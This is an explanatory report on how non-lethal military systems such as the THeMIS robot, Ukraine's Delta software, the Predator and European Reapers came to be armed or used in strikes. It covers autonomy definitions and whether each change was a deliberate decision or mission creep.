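# From support to strike: how non-lethal military autonomy comes to be used in weapons

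## What separates a support system from a weapon?

Armed forces use uncrewed vehicles and software for many tasks that involve no shooting, such as watching roads, carrying ammunition, fetching the wounded and clearing mines. A support system is a vehicle or program that does this kind of work and does not itself apply force. Some support systems later carry guns or explosives, and some programs that began as maps or video feeds later help to decide what a missile hits. Such a change is called mission creep when a system approved for support reaches a strike role in steps, without anyone approving the change as a whole. Treaties, export controls, procurement rules and suppliers' own conditions might prevent this, but only if the people who write them can say where support stops. That is difficult, as the example of a cargo robot shows.

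### The parts of a cargo robot

The THeMIS is a low, tracked uncrewed ground vehicle (UGV), 2.4 metres long, made by the Estonian company Milrem Robotics. Santos (2025) reported in *Milrem Robotics reveals armed UGV to be supplied to Ukraine* that Ukraine has used it since 2022 for transport, casualty evacuation and mine clearance.

The platform is the vehicle itself, made up of two tracks, a hybrid drive and a frame. It weighs 1,650 kg, according to Milrem Robotics' *Product Brochure*, and has a top speed of 20 km/h. The payload is whatever sits in the bay between the tracks, up to a rated 750 kg. Cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, cover every direction. An encrypted radio lets an operator drive the robot from up to 10 km away. Milrem's optional navigation software kit, MIFIK, lets the robot drive a planned route, avoid obstacles, follow a person and return home,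 all without satellite positioning. Shephard Media's *Milrem demonstrates autonomous capabilities* describes a demonstration in which one THeMIS followed another between two waypoints, stopping when a person stepped into its path and driving on once the way was clear.

In 2025, Milrem and the Ukrainian company Frontline replaced the cargo on the THeMIS ground vehicle with the Buria, a remote weapon station (a powered mount that an operator aims and fires from a distance) holding a 40 mm automatic grenade launcher. Barton (2025), in *Grenade launcher RWS integrated onto THeMIS UGV for Ukraine*, reported live-fire trials in Ukraine. Milrem's announcement, reproduced in EDR Magazine's *Milrem Robotics and Frontline integrate THeMIS UGV and Buria RWS* (2025), gives a range of up to 1,100 metres.

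Very little of the robot has to change to arm it. The trade site Army Technology describes an earlier armed version, the ADDER, as having "the same base platform" as the unarmed one. The tracks and drive stay, and the driving cameras, radio and navigation kit can stay too. The gun mostly adds its own mount, sights, ammunition and firing controls, and it needs an operator who knows how to use them. The radio link also becomes more important, since it now carries orders to fire as well as to steer.

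The MIFIK software can also run on other uncrewed vehicles, according to Milrem in Shephard Media's *Milrem puts THeMIS through its paces in Italy* (2020). So the word "robot" covers at least two things, a chassis and a program, that can change roles independently, and a rule about one may not cover the other at all.

### Where support work meets the kill chain

Militaries describe a strike as a sequence of six steps, called the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess. A drone that carries only a camera can take part in four of them. For example, the drone spots a truck behind a tree line (find), and its operator works out the truck's coordinates (fix) and keeps it in view as it moves (track). An officer decides to hit the truck and picks a weapon (target), a mortar crew fires (engage), and the drone checks whether the truck still runs (assess).

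A strike function is any part of selecting a target and applying force to it. The drone in this story was still a support system, because the officer selected the target and the mortar applied the force. But small additions to the software can make that distinction less clear. A program that draws a box around every vehicle in the drone's video is a little closer to selection than plain video is. A program that ranks those vehicles and puts one at the top of the officer's screen is closer still. If the officer approves whatever is at the top, it is not obvious whether the officer or the program selected the target.

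Logistics supports the chain less directly, by keeping its people and weapons supplied. According to Fiorenza (2025), in *Ukraine conflict*, Germany paid for 15 THeMIS robots that mainly carry supplies in Ukraine, including ammunition. A robot that brings grenades to a gun crew contributes to the use of force, but if that made it a weapon, every army truck would be one too. The useful distinction therefore has to be between contributing to force and applying it.

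Manufacturers' product names do not always follow the line between support system and weapon. Milrem's brochure lists a mortar carrier, for mortars up to 81 mm, under the *cargo* version of the THeMIS, with a suspension meant for both transport and "utilization of the mortar". The robot is only transporting the mortar if soldiers set it on the ground before firing, but it is a gun carriage if they fire from the vehicle. The brochure's observation version can gather information for commanders and also help "to deliver a kinetic effect", meaning help to hit a target. A label such as "cargo" or "observe" is therefore fairly weak evidence of what a vehicle does.

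### Armed is one property, autonomous is another

Whether a machine carries a weapon is a separate question from how much of its work is done by software. The most widely borrowed terms for describing this autonomy come from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. The directive covers only weapons and excludes unarmed platforms, however autonomous they are.

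The directive calls a platform remotely operated if a person who is not on board actively controls it. A semi-autonomous weapon system is one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and identify possible targets, suggest them to the operator, time the shot and steer the weapon over the last stretch (terminal guidance), as long as a person still decides which targets to engage. A specific target group means something like one particular formation of enemy tanks, not any tank of a given model.

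A weapon system is autonomous if, after someone activates it, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes operator-supervised weapons, which a person can stop but which don't need a person's approval to engage. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the earlier version of the directive said "human operator" here and that the 2023 version dropped "human". This change matters little because the new text defines an operator as a person, so a program cannot fill the role.

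Many writers use a different set of terms for roughly the same distinctions. A human is "in the loop" if the weapon needs approval for each engagement, "on the loop" if the human supervises and can intervene, and "out of the loop" if neither holds. The 2026 Just Security essay *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* criticizes how freely people mix these terms, and it also points out an ambiguity in the official ones. Suppose a brigade launches a drone swarm at a formation of tanks, and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether drones that then search for individual tanks are still attacking the group the operator selected. The official wording may change soon, since a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days.

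A further confusion comes from vehicles. When a robot maker writes "autonomous" it usually means that the robot drives itself, which is not the property that worries people about weapons. Sweden bought the cargo THeMIS with the MIFIK kit for trials, as Savage (2024), in *Sweden acquires THeMIS UGV for trials*, reported. That robot can drive itself and has no weapon at all. The Buria version has a weapon, and a person aims it. Driving and target selection need separate columns:

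| | A person steers | Software steers | Software picks targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unarmed** | Cargo THeMIS on its radio link | Cargo THeMIS with the navigation kit | A program that nominates targets for other weapons |
| **Armed** | THeMIS with a grenade launcher and a remote gunner | The same vehicle with the navigation kit and the same gunner | Harpy, an Israeli drone that finds and attacks radars |

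A system can move through this table in any order. A supply robot may drive itself years before anyone gives it a gun, or it may get the gun while a soldier still drives it with a joystick. The bottom right corner is not new, since the Harpy dates from the early 1990s.

### Four changes that turn support into strike

The most visible change is mounting a weapon on a support platform, as with the Buria. The robot and the weapon often come from different companies. In October 2026 two Ukrainian firms, Partner-VS and ROBONEERS, agreed to fit five variants of ROBONEERS' Saber weapon station to Partner-VS's VEPR robot, according to Militarnyi's *VEPR UGV to Receive Saber Combat Modules from ROBONEERS* (2026). A photograph is usually enough to confirm this kind of change.

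A support system's data can begin to direct weapons without any change in how the system looks. Ukraine's battlefield software Delta started in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made to show soldiers in the Donbas what was in front of them. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how Delta grew one application at a time, adding friend-or-foe identification, live drone video with AI analysis and much else. The US Army secretary has since told senators that Delta joins every drone, sensor and "shooting platform" in one network. The software now connects information about targets to the units that can strike them. CSIS proposes that software of this kind should itself count as an autonomous weapon system once it can select and engage targets without an operator, but the usual practice is still to look at the drone or the munition.

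Software can also move from a support system into a weapon. MIFIK's functions, for example, can take a load of water to a trench or a missile launcher to a firing position, and Milrem's brochure offers them for the second use on a THeMIS with anti-tank missiles. The cargo robot that first used the code may go on carrying water, so anyone who watches only that robot will miss the transfer. Navigation code does not select targets, so its transfer is less troubling than that of code that recognises people or vehicles. Milrem lists "target detection" among the functions of its command software, which can run many robots at once.

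The last change is that a force permits an armed system to select targets that a person used to select, which may not require altering the machine at all. Just Security gives the example of the American company Anduril's Altius drones, which can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks among themselves. Anduril has marketed them with an operator "on the loop", yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final call on each engagement. If so, a standing order could turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one overnight. The directive's wording leaves room for this, because it defines semi-autonomous weapons by what someone *intends* them to do and autonomous weapons by what they *can* do.

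Permission is also the hardest of these changes for outsiders to verify. A 2021 UN report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya attacking retreating forces without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had chosen their own targets, but the manufacturer disputes this. The autonomy of Russia's V2U attack drone is also in doubt. Just Security cites reports that the drone can select and engage targets without an operator. CSIS calls it fully autonomous but also says that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone.

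### When a change counts as mission creep

These changes count as mission creep only when they result from a series of steps, each perhaps sensible, and nobody considered at any point where the steps led. Sometimes a government instead decides openly to arm a support system, as the United States did when it put missiles on its Predator surveillance drone. One can object to such a decision, but somebody made it and can answer for it. In other cases, the designer meant the system to carry weapons from the start, and the support period was only the first part of the plan. To call a case mission creep, one needs evidence of the original purpose, the steps, who approved each step, and what happened to comparable systems.

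The THeMIS as a product quite clearly fails the test of original purpose. Army Technology's coverage of its launch included the ADDER version, which has a weapon station from Singapore. Buyers could read in the brochure that users can rapidly reconfigure the vehicle from transport to "being weaponized". EDGE Group, the Emirati group that owns Milrem, offers a "strike" configuration even on its page for the casualty-evacuation version, *THeMIS CASEVAC*.

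The steps and the approvals matter more for the individual vehicles in Ukraine. Unarmed THeMIS vehicles had been working there since 2022, when Milrem announced the first armed one for Ukraine in January 2025. Live-fire trials had taken place by August. For the next batch, the Netherlands has pledged more than 100 vehicles, and a Dutch plant had finished the first of them by June 2026, according to Sprenger (2026), in *Dutch plant for combat-zone robots offers fresh supply pipeline for Ukraine*. The Dutch company VDL Defentec helps Milrem assemble them, and Ukrainian suppliers will fit them out, as the defence publisher Janes reported. As an example, a Milrem director told visiting journalists about a THeMIS fitted with the Buria, according to Fiorenza.

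Whether a gun on one of those robots would be mission creep depends on what the Dutch government agreed to. If it approved robots for Ukraine to equip as it sees fit, that decision also covered arming them. If it approved carriers and ambulances, and a Ukrainian workshop later added a grenade launcher because a brigade asked for one, then every party acted within its own authority and none of them decided to send an armed robot. The hardware would be the same in both cases, so an observer could distinguish them only from the paperwork.

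Armed robots make news and robots that keep hauling crates mostly don't, so a collection of famous examples will suggest that every support system is on its way to becoming a weapon. Comparable systems, such as the 15 German-funded robots, are a useful check on that impression. These robots have the same chassis and serve in the same war, and nearby Ukrainian companies could arm them. In September 2025, more than three years into the full-scale war, they were still mainly carrying cargo.

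## How did the Predator become an armed aircraft?

The United States began flying the Predator, a propeller-driven drone, for surveillance in 1995 and first fired missiles from it in 2001. Historians can follow the change almost week by week because the officers who made it were proud of it and kept their briefing slides. *Predator's Big Safari* (Whittle, 2011) gives the fullest chronology, based on those slides and more than two years of interviews. The Air Force Association published it, and Whittle argues that the Air Force, not the CIA, deserves the credit for the armed Predator, so other histories are a useful check.

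### A camera over Bosnia

In 1993 the Clinton White House found that it could learn very little about the fighting in Bosnia from satellites and spy planes. Pentagon civilians wrote a one-page memo asking for a drone that could stay over an area for at least 24 hours carrying 400 to 500 pounds of cameras and radar. None of the armed services had shown much interest in such an aircraft (Vincent, 2019, *Innovation, technology and security*). General Atomics, a Californian company, won the contract. Its Predator was 27 feet long, cruised at 80 knots and ran on a small four-cylinder engine. A pilot and a sensor operator controlled it from a ground station. Predators began watching Bosnia in the summer of 1995. They flew 80 missions there in 120 days, and their operators lost two of the ten aircraft.

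The memo called only for sensors. According to *Military Innovation in the Third Age of U.S. Unmanned Aviation, 1991–2015* (Grant, 2020), the designer, Abraham Karem, did not originally intend the aircraft to fire weapons either. But Thomas Cassidy, who ran the aircraft business at General Atomics, told Whittle that he had hoped from the earliest days to arm it. The wings already had hardpoints, reinforced places for hanging a load. In 1996 the House of Representatives voted to authorise $10 million for testing guided weapons on drones, but the Pentagon objected and a House-Senate conference dropped the provision.

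### The laser

The first real step toward arming the Predator came during NATO's air war over Kosovo in the spring of 1999. Allied pilots mostly stayed above 15,000 feet to avoid anti-aircraft missiles, and cloud often hid the ground from them. Predators could fly below the cloud and find Serb vehicles, but the allied pilots could not see the drones' video. Controllers in Italy could, so they had to describe each location to the pilots over the radio. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Predator Grew Teeth* (2009) describes pilots looking for a building with an orange roof in an area full of orange roofs.

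One remedy was a map display showing which patch of ground the camera was pointed at. The other was a laser designator, which puts a spot of laser light on a target so that other aircraft or their bombs can find it. On 14 April 1999 the Air Force's acquisition office ordered one for the Predator within three weeks.

The order went to Big Safari, an Air Force office that adapts aircraft for special and often secret missions. It had taken over the purchase and modification of Predators in 1998. Big Safari is largely exempt from the requirements studies, design reviews and formal tests that slow ordinary military purchases, and its staff aim for what they call "the 80 percent solution". They found a laser turret that the Navy was buying for its helicopters and used it to replace the Predator's camera turret. The new turret could point a laser at targets, but the aircraft lost some of its ability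 to watch because the turret had only an infrared camera and no daylight one.

A test on 4 May went well until the nose gear collapsed on landing and wrecked the turret. On 12 May crewed jets dropped four bombs on targets that a second Predator had marked, and three hit. The aircraft left for Bosnia on 22 May, 38 days after the order, which is probably the source of the 38-day figure in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

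Historians disagree about whether anyone used the laser in combat. Vincent writes that the bombing ended before anyone could. Whittle describes a strike on 2 June, when a sensor operator watched a Serb military vehicle go into a barn or garage and held the laser on the building while an A-10 attack aircraft bombed it. Whittle is probably right, since he names the operator and his account fits the magazine's report of a first combat mission one day before the Serbs gave in. If the strike happened, the Predator had a strike function in June 1999, because aiming is part of applying force. That was some twenty months before it launched a missile in flight.

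When the Predators came home from the war, Air Combat Command, which owned them, put the laser turrets into storage and refitted the old cameras. The command had refused to take responsibility for the modified aircraft even during the war and, in Vincent's account, considered the change a "violation of doctrine". General John Jumper, who had suggested the laser while commanding US air forces in Europe, took over Air Combat Command in February 2000 and asked about progress on the lasers. He was furious to learn that they were "not part of the program".

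A rule against mission creep should work much like this, though Air Force histories treat the episode as a story about red tape. The strike function was added in an emergency, no standing requirement covered it, and the command that owned the aircraft removed it when the emergency ended. The rule was weak because it depended on what that command wanted, and the command now had a new commander.

### Jumper's decision

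In a message on 1 May 2000, Jumper's command told Air Force headquarters that the idea of the Predator as just a reconnaissance asset "no longer applies". The aircraft would get its laser back, and the command would take "the next logical step" and arm it.

Jumper had long wanted to shorten the kill chain. Over Kosovo, it had repeatedly failed when one crew handed a target to another. The laser made this handover easier, and a missile on the same aircraft would make it unnecessary.

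The Air Force was initially divided over which weapon to use. Major General Michael Kostelnik, who ran its armament centre, wanted the Predator to carry his Small Smart Bomb, a 250-pound design with only one test article. Big Safari preferred the Hellfire, a laser-guided anti-tank missile that Army helicopters had fired in the 1991 Gulf War. It weighed about 100 pounds, and the Army had more than 11,000 in stock, according to Whittle's *Hellfire Meets Predator* in Air & Space Magazine. The Navy had already fired Hellfires with the same model of laser turret that Big Safari had used for Kosovo. Big Safari had solved the aiming problem in 1999 and the turrets were still in storage, so it mainly needed a weapon to use with them.

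At a briefing on 21 June, Jumper heard that the Hellfire was available immediately, while the Small Smart Bomb and a small cruise missile were years from production. He chose the Hellfire and asked for a detailed plan. Three weeks later he received two plans, a cautious one and a fast one that carried "high technical risk" and would disrupt other work on the Predator. Whittle dates this second meeting to 13 July in the 2011 paper and to 14 July in the magazine. Jumper spoke privately with Cassidy, who made a bolder offer, and then told the group that it would have $3 million and should carry out both plans.

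| | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Integrating the Hellfire, June estimate (Whittle) | $485,000 | Missile available immediately |
| Cautious plan, July | $1.3 million | Nine months |
| Fast plan, July | $1.5 million | Twelve weeks |
| Cassidy's private offer | $2 million | Two months |
| Routine estimate (Air & Space Forces Magazine) | $15 million | Five years |
| Jumper's reply, same source | $3 million | Three months |

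The routine estimate doesn't match the slides, on which even the cautious plan took nine months. According to the magazine, this estimate was the first answer Jumper received, and he replied with $3 million, three months and a promise to "take responsibility for failures". The estimate may have come from an ordinary acquisition office before Big Safari's plans reached him, or the contrast may have grown as the story was retold. The $3 million figure is much more reliable, since both accounts include it.

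### Fitting the missile

William Grimes, the director of Big Safari, began by asking the Army's missile experts whether he could fire a Hellfire from a Predator "without knocking it out of the sky", but nobody was sure.

The first problem was weight, because each hardpoint could carry only 100 pounds and the missile alone weighed nearly that much. The engineers designed new ribs and braces for the wings and reduced the helicopter launcher from four missiles to one. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives a limit of 175 pounds for the missile and rails together, presumably for the strengthened wing.

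The launch itself worried the team more. A spring holds the missile on its rail until the rocket pushes hard enough to break free, which takes 600 pounds of thrust on a helicopter. That much force might have torn off a Predator's wing, so the team had to reduce it to about 235 pounds. They also worried about the exhaust, which reached 1,050 degrees Fahrenheit. Analysis showed that the missile would be 16 feet past the nose within a quarter of a second, so the tail would be exposed to no more than 440 degrees and the wings to no more than 170. The missile's software also needed changes, because it was designed for launches from below 2,000 feet and the Predator normally flew at about 15,000.

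Legal questions delayed the work longer than any of these problems. The team stopped for ten days around the start of September because Congress had not yet approved the project as a new start. They then could not attach a missile to a complete Predator because of an unresolved question under the INF Treaty, an arms-control agreement with Moscow. So they took the wings off, propped them on sawhorses and ran wires from the launcher to the fuselage. By 17 October they had done all they could without clearance, which came on 22 December.

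On 23 January 2001, the team chained a Predator to a concrete pad on a mountain at China Lake, California, and fired an inert Hellfire into a tank three miles away. They fired another inert missile from the air on 16 February and a live one on 21 February. Sources disagree about the date of the first Hellfire shot partly because each of these tests was a first of some kind.

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Predator was ready to use the Hellfire 61 days after Jumper's challenge. That can't be right if the challenge was the July meeting, because the first live shot came 223 days after it. But the live shot on 21 February came exactly 61 days after the clearance on 22 December, so most likely someone counted from the clearance and others later mistook the starting point for Jumper's challenge. The magazine's figure also leaves out the testing and modification that continued through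 the summer of 2001.

The Predator went from a general's message to a live shot in less than ten months, which is still very fast for a new weapon. The missile and the laser already existed, and Big Safari could skip most of the steps where others might have objected. Some of those steps would have revealed problems. Based on trials in October 2000, the Pentagon's testing office judged that even the unarmed Predator was not "operationally effective or suitable".

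### The hunt for bin Laden

In a popular version of the story, told in Bowden's *How the Predator Drone Changed the Character of War*, a Predator finds Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan in 2000, nobody can strike in time, and exasperated officials ask for a missile on the drone. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives a similar account, in which Jumper asked for Hellfires because he knew of Predator footage that almost certainly showed bin Laden.

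The plan to arm the Predator came before the aircraft's first flight over Afghanistan, which the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks of 2001, dates to 7 September 2000. Jumper had announced the plan four months earlier and funded it eight weeks earlier. Whittle's claim in Air & Space Magazine that the project "originally had nothing to do with" the CIA's pursuit of bin Laden also fits what the inquiry heard from others. The commission's final report credits Jumper with starting the armed version. *Intelligence Policy*, an earlier staff paper by the commission, adds that counterterrorism officials learned of the Air Force's effort in the autumn of 2000, when it was already under way.

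The two efforts were not entirely separate, though. Whittle's own 2011 paper reports that Big Safari's staff were puzzled in mid-2000 about why Jumper suddenly wanted an armed Predator within four months, and it suggests that the urgency was "likely coming from the White House". President Clinton had been pressing for months for a way to get at bin Laden. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, proposed unarmed Predator flights over Afghanistan on 25 April, six days before Jumper's message. The timing suggests White House pressure on the project, but this is an inference, and it would explain the project's pace more than its origin. Vincent's description of the two efforts as a "convergence" seems about right.

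The CIA had good reasons to want a missile on the Predator. In September 2000 the unarmed aircraft twice filmed a tall man in white who was probably bin Laden. The plan had been to call in cruise missiles from submarines, but at the second sighting none was in position. Samuel Berger, Clinton's national security adviser, had also written that knowing bin Laden's location would not be enough, and that he would want some assurance that bin Laden would stay there. A missile already overhead makes it much less important to predict whether a target will stay in place, which had also been a problem with tanks in Kosovo.

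The Hellfire's warhead was designed to pierce armour and was poorly suited to the new target. In the spring of 2001 the CIA paid Big Safari to build an adobe house at China Lake like the one bin Laden used. The team put plywood figures inside and fired Hellfires into the house. The warhead went through the wall and buried itself in the ground, and anyone not very close to it would probably have survived. The team began asking the Army about a version that would scatter fragments.

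### From Nevada to Kandahar

While the engineers worked on this, senior officials argued over who would use the aircraft. A Predator cost about $3 million, and the Pentagon and the CIA each thought the other should pay if one crashed. George Tenet, the CIA's director, wanted to know who would fire and whether the country's leaders were comfortable with the CIA doing so outside the military chain of command. On 1 August 2001 a committee of deputies concluded that the CIA could legally kill bin Laden with a Predator. It left the decisions about who would pay, who would authorize a strike and who would fire to their superiors, who met on 4 September and agreed that the country needed the armed Predator but that it was not ready. Condoleezza Rice, the new national security adviser, talked about the following spring as a possible date.

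A week later al-Qaeda attacked New York and Washington. "We just took what we had and deployed it," the Air Force's program manager told the Commission. Three days after the attacks a team was in Uzbekistan with three armed Predators, and soon a crew was flying them over Afghanistan from a ground station in the CIA's car park in Virginia.

On 7 October 2001, the first night of the war, that crew followed the Taliban leader Mullah Omar from Kandahar to a compound in the countryside. General Tommy Franks, who commanded the campaign, ordered a shot. The missile destroyed a vehicle and killed a couple of men, apparently bodyguards. A regular Air Force crew flew a second Predator, carrying only sensors, over Afghanistan the same night.

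In December Jumper, by now the Air Force's chief of staff, approved a requirement to fit every Predator with Hellfires. The laser designator, which Air Combat Command had once removed as outside the program, was now part of it. In 2002, about three years after the Predator first carried a laser, the Air Force changed the aircraft's official name from RQ-1 to MQ-1, replacing the R for reconnaissance with an M for multi-role.

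### Decision or drift

Adding the missile was clearly a deliberate decision rather than mission creep. A general put his intention in writing, chose among weapons and found the money. Congressional leaders approved the new start, and government lawyers examined the treaty. All of them knew that the project would arm a surveillance drone.

The laser is a more doubtful case. The Air Force's leaders ordered it as a wartime fix for a communication problem, and there is little evidence that they saw it as the start of an armed drone. A year later, Jumper's command called arming the Predator the "next logical step", which made the laser look like the first half of a plan. The congressman behind the 1996 provision had used the same phrase before the Predator had a laser, so the argument for arming it did not really depend on the laser. But the laser did make arming the aircraft easier, which probably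 mattered more than the argument.

The weapon's purpose changed more than its hardware did. Jumper approved an aircraft that could hit fleeting targets for military commanders. Within about a year, the CIA was preparing to use it to kill particular people in a country the United States was not at war with. Officials saw this coming and argued about it at length, but they had still not settled who could give the order to fire when the attacks of 11 September ended the discussion. By then the aircraft was nearly ready.

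## Were other unarmed drones and robots armed later?

People remember the Predator mainly for its missiles, so it is a poor guide to what usually happens to surveillance drones. Other armed forces kept their drones unarmed for years or never tried to arm them. Three decades before the Predator, the US Air Force hit a target with a missile fired from a drone, then dropped the idea.

### The Firebee's missile

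The Firebee was a small jet that the Ryan company built from 1948 as a target for fighter pilots and gunners. In the early 1950s the Air Force asked Ryan what else the drone could do. According to Clark's study for the US Air Force's Air University, the company suggested reconnaissance and weapons delivery. Reconnaissance came first, and Firebee variants later photographed North Vietnam. In late 1964 Ryan began to show that the drone could also lift weapons, starting with two 250-pound bombs and working up to a load of 1,000 pounds.

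In August 1970 Soviet-made anti-aircraft missiles appeared along the Suez Canal, and the US government did not want to send piloted jets against them. This led to a contract in March 1971 for Ryan to build an armed version, the BGM-34A, which it assembled from parts of six different drones. Big Safari, the office that later armed the Predator, managed the work.

On 14 December 1971, an operator on the ground flew the drone toward an old radar van in the desert, watching through a television camera in the drone's nose. The van appeared on the screen at about five miles. At three miles the operator switched to the picture from the seeker of a Maverick missile under the wing. The missile locked on at two and a half miles and hit the van about nine seconds after launch.

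The next month the Air Force asked how many such drones it could quickly send to Southeast Asia, but it never sent any. North Vietnamese crews hid their missile sites so well that pilots overhead could not find them, and a television camera was unlikely to do better. The radio link was also too easy to jam.

Sources disagree about whether anyone else used the armed Firebee. Clark writes that Israel fired Mavericks from it at Egyptian missile sites and armoured vehicles in October 1973, and that in December the Israelis acknowledged having used armed drones. Whittle wrote in Air & Space Magazine that nobody put the armed Firebees into operation. Israel also flew American target drones as decoys in that war, so it may have been referring to those, but Clark's account is too specific to dismiss.

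The last version, the BGM-34C, had interchangeable noses for reconnaissance, electronic warfare and strike. The Air Force considered buying 145 of them, but spent the first of the money on spare parts for piloted aircraft. High running costs were much of the reason. A transport plane had to launch each drone, and a helicopter had to collect it as it came down by parachute. According to Motherboard, the Air Force estimated that 18 missions a day would take eight launch planes and 25 helicopters, at more than $35 million a year. A wing of 72 Phantom jets cost $25 million.

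Arms control also made it harder to arm drones. Under the SALT II treaty, which the US and Soviet leaders signed in June 1979, testing one long-range drone with weapons made every drone of its type count as a weapon carrier, including those with only cameras. But the Air Force had lost interest by then, and it put more than 60 of its drones into storage that year.

The Firebee could carry far more than the early Predator, its missile already existed, and the same office converted it in under a year. So the difficulty of adding a weapon does not explain why the two drones fared differently. The Predator could take off from a runway and wait over a target for most of a day, which no piloted jet could do. The Firebee offered a more expensive way to do what jets already did. The idea of one drone with exchangeable roles did survive. Lewis (2026), in *Firebee*, a video for the Air Force Research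 Laboratory, traces it forward to the XQ-67A, a recent experimental drone.

### A weapon that became a camera

The QH-50 DASH, a small drone helicopter that often appears in histories of armed drones, was designed from the start to carry weapons, so it is not an example of mission creep. The US Navy wanted a way to attack Soviet submarines from old destroyers whose decks were too small for a full-size helicopter. In April 1958 it hired Gyrodyne to design an "unmanned torpedo-carrying helicopter", according to *Gyrodyne DSN/QH-50 DASH*. The finished aircraft could carry two homing torpedoes or a nuclear depth bomb.

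DASH later moved from strike to support. Smithsonian magazine's *D.A.S.H. Goes to War* describes how ships off Vietnam used DASH helicopters with television cameras to see where their shells landed. In the usual kill-chain terms, this was assessment, plus some help with aiming. Crews never used the torpedoes or depth bombs in combat. The Navy lost many of the helicopters to electronic faults and operator error, and had cancelled the programme by 1971 because of its cost. It used the remaining helicopters as targets until 1997.

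### France arms its Reapers

France bought the Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, because its own surveillance drones were wearing out. While negotiating for the first two, the government said they would support French operations in the Sahel, according to a text published by the French National Assembly. The defence plan for 2014–2019 listed twelve Reapers under "knowledge and anticipation", according to another National Assembly document. The first aircraft arrived in the region unarmed around the start of 2014.

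France's unarmed Reapers were soon used in strikes. *The French Turn to Armed Drones* (Jeangène Vilmer, 2017) quotes the head of the French air force as saying that the Reapers were "already in the loop". They designated targets and guided missiles fired by helicopters and bombs dropped by Mirage jets. The Predator had played the same role with its laser over Kosovo. At the time, French ministers were still discussing whether to arm the Reapers.

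Jeangène Vilmer, who directed a research institute at the defence ministry and favoured arming the drones, gives the military case. The drones found people in a vast desert, but the jets often needed more than two hours to arrive. By then, a vehicle that could have been hit safely in the open had sometimes driven into a town. The jets also carried 500-pound bombs, which kill over a wider area than a Hellfire missile.

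Much of the resistance came from inside the armed forces. Some officers feared that armed drones would take money from other programmes, and the air force secured the renovation of its Mirage 2000Ds before it backed the idea. Others, more often in the army, thought it wrong to kill without risking one's own life. The defence minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, believed in armed drones but left the decision to his successor rather than risk a controversy at the end of his term.

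In May 2017 a French Senate committee recommended arming the Reapers. Its report, *Drones d'observation et drones armés* (Perrin, Roger and colleagues), found no rule of international law against doing so. It asked the government to restrict strikes to armed conflicts in which France was engaged and to inform the public about their effects. The committee could only advise, but on 5 September the new armed forces minister, Florence Parly, announced the decision to arm the drones, starting with the six Reapers France already had (Associated Press, *France will start arming its military surveillance drones*, 2017).

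Preparing the aircraft took another two years, by which time they had been unarmed for nearly six. Lert (2019) described a firing campaign from Niger on 15–17 December 2019, in which Reapers dropped four bombs. Their armourers had trained with Americans. On 21 December a Reaper and a Mirage patrol fired on fighters who had attacked French commandos in a Malian forest. The French command called this "the first operational strike by an armed drone", according to an AFP report on SpaceWar.

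After that the change was quick. In 2020 Reapers carried out 58 percent of French air strikes in the Sahel, according to *Se préparer à la « guerre des drones »*, by the senators Perrin, Roger and colleagues. A speaker at a French National Assembly committee in 2021 put the share at nearly half. The senators wrote that arming the Reaper had been controversial in 2017 but was no longer debated. They now wanted to arm the army's smaller Patroller drone too, partly so that it could compete with American, Israeli and Turkish drones for export orders.

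### Germany waits for a second vote

In Germany, parliament had much more control. The defence ministry needs the Bundestag budget committee's approval for large purchases, so a coalition partner could block the weapons without passing a law against them.

German forces had been using the Israeli Heron 1 for surveillance in Afghanistan and Mali. It was too small to carry weapons, according to DW's *German MPs approve leasing arms-capable drones* (2018). The defence minister, Ursula von der Leyen, had been pushing since early 2016 for the larger Heron TP, which could carry them. The budget committee approved the lease on 13 June 2018, which meant Germany would get an aircraft that could carry missiles and put off the debate about arming it.

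By the autumn of 2020 the Social Democrats, the junior party in the government, seemed ready to agree. The conditions under discussion included having pilots work from camps in the country where the drones flew and requiring parliament to approve armed missions, according to RUSI's *The Latecomer*. Then the party's leader, Norbert Walter-Borjans, objected that the line between protecting soldiers and "killing with a joystick" was extremely thin. He also said that the Bundestag had not debated the matter enough. DW's *No armed drones for the German army* reported that this puzzled many of his colleagues, because the debate had been going on for years. Olaf Scholz, the Social Democratic finance minister, held back the bill that needed the budget committee's approval, according to *Armed drones* (2020).

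The restriction lasted until April 2022, six weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Scholz was now chancellor, and the committees approved 140 missiles for 152.6 million euros, 60 of them for training. The defence ministry argued that the Russian attack had changed Europe's security and made arming the drones urgent, AFP reported on SpaceWar. This is a bit odd as a military argument, because Perrin and colleagues had noted in 2017 that drones of this class are too fragile for well-defended airspace, which would rule out using them in much of a war with Russia. The invasion probably led to the approval mainly by making an armed Heron TP more acceptable to German politicians.

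The aircraft had gone just under four years without approved weapons. *Heron TP in Israel* (2022) dates the start of the public debate to a committee hearing in 2014, eight years earlier. The aircraft could now be armed, but *German Coalition Agrees on $166 Million Budget to Arm Drones* reports that a draft resolution seen by Bloomberg allowed combat use only with parliament's explicit approval.

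Germany has since started buying drones that are built as weapons. *Bundestag approves kamikaze drones* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the budget committee approved an initial 540 million euros' worth of drones that crash into their targets, with tens of thousands planned. A state that can buy ready-made attack drones has less reason to arm its surveillance drones, so a low number of conversions may not indicate much restraint.

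### Italy and the Netherlands

Italy also bought Reapers for surveillance, but it needed US approval to arm them. It had flown them unarmed for years when the State Department approved a sale of missiles, bombs and mounting equipment in November 2015. The Netherlands bought four Reapers as unarmed surveillance aircraft, and its defence ministry announced in June 2023 that it would arm them, little more than a year after they began flying.

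France, Germany, Italy and Spain are developing the Eurodrone together, and Perrin and colleagues reported in 2021 that the four countries still disagreed about whether to arm it.

### Aircraft that stayed unarmed, and a robot that got a gun

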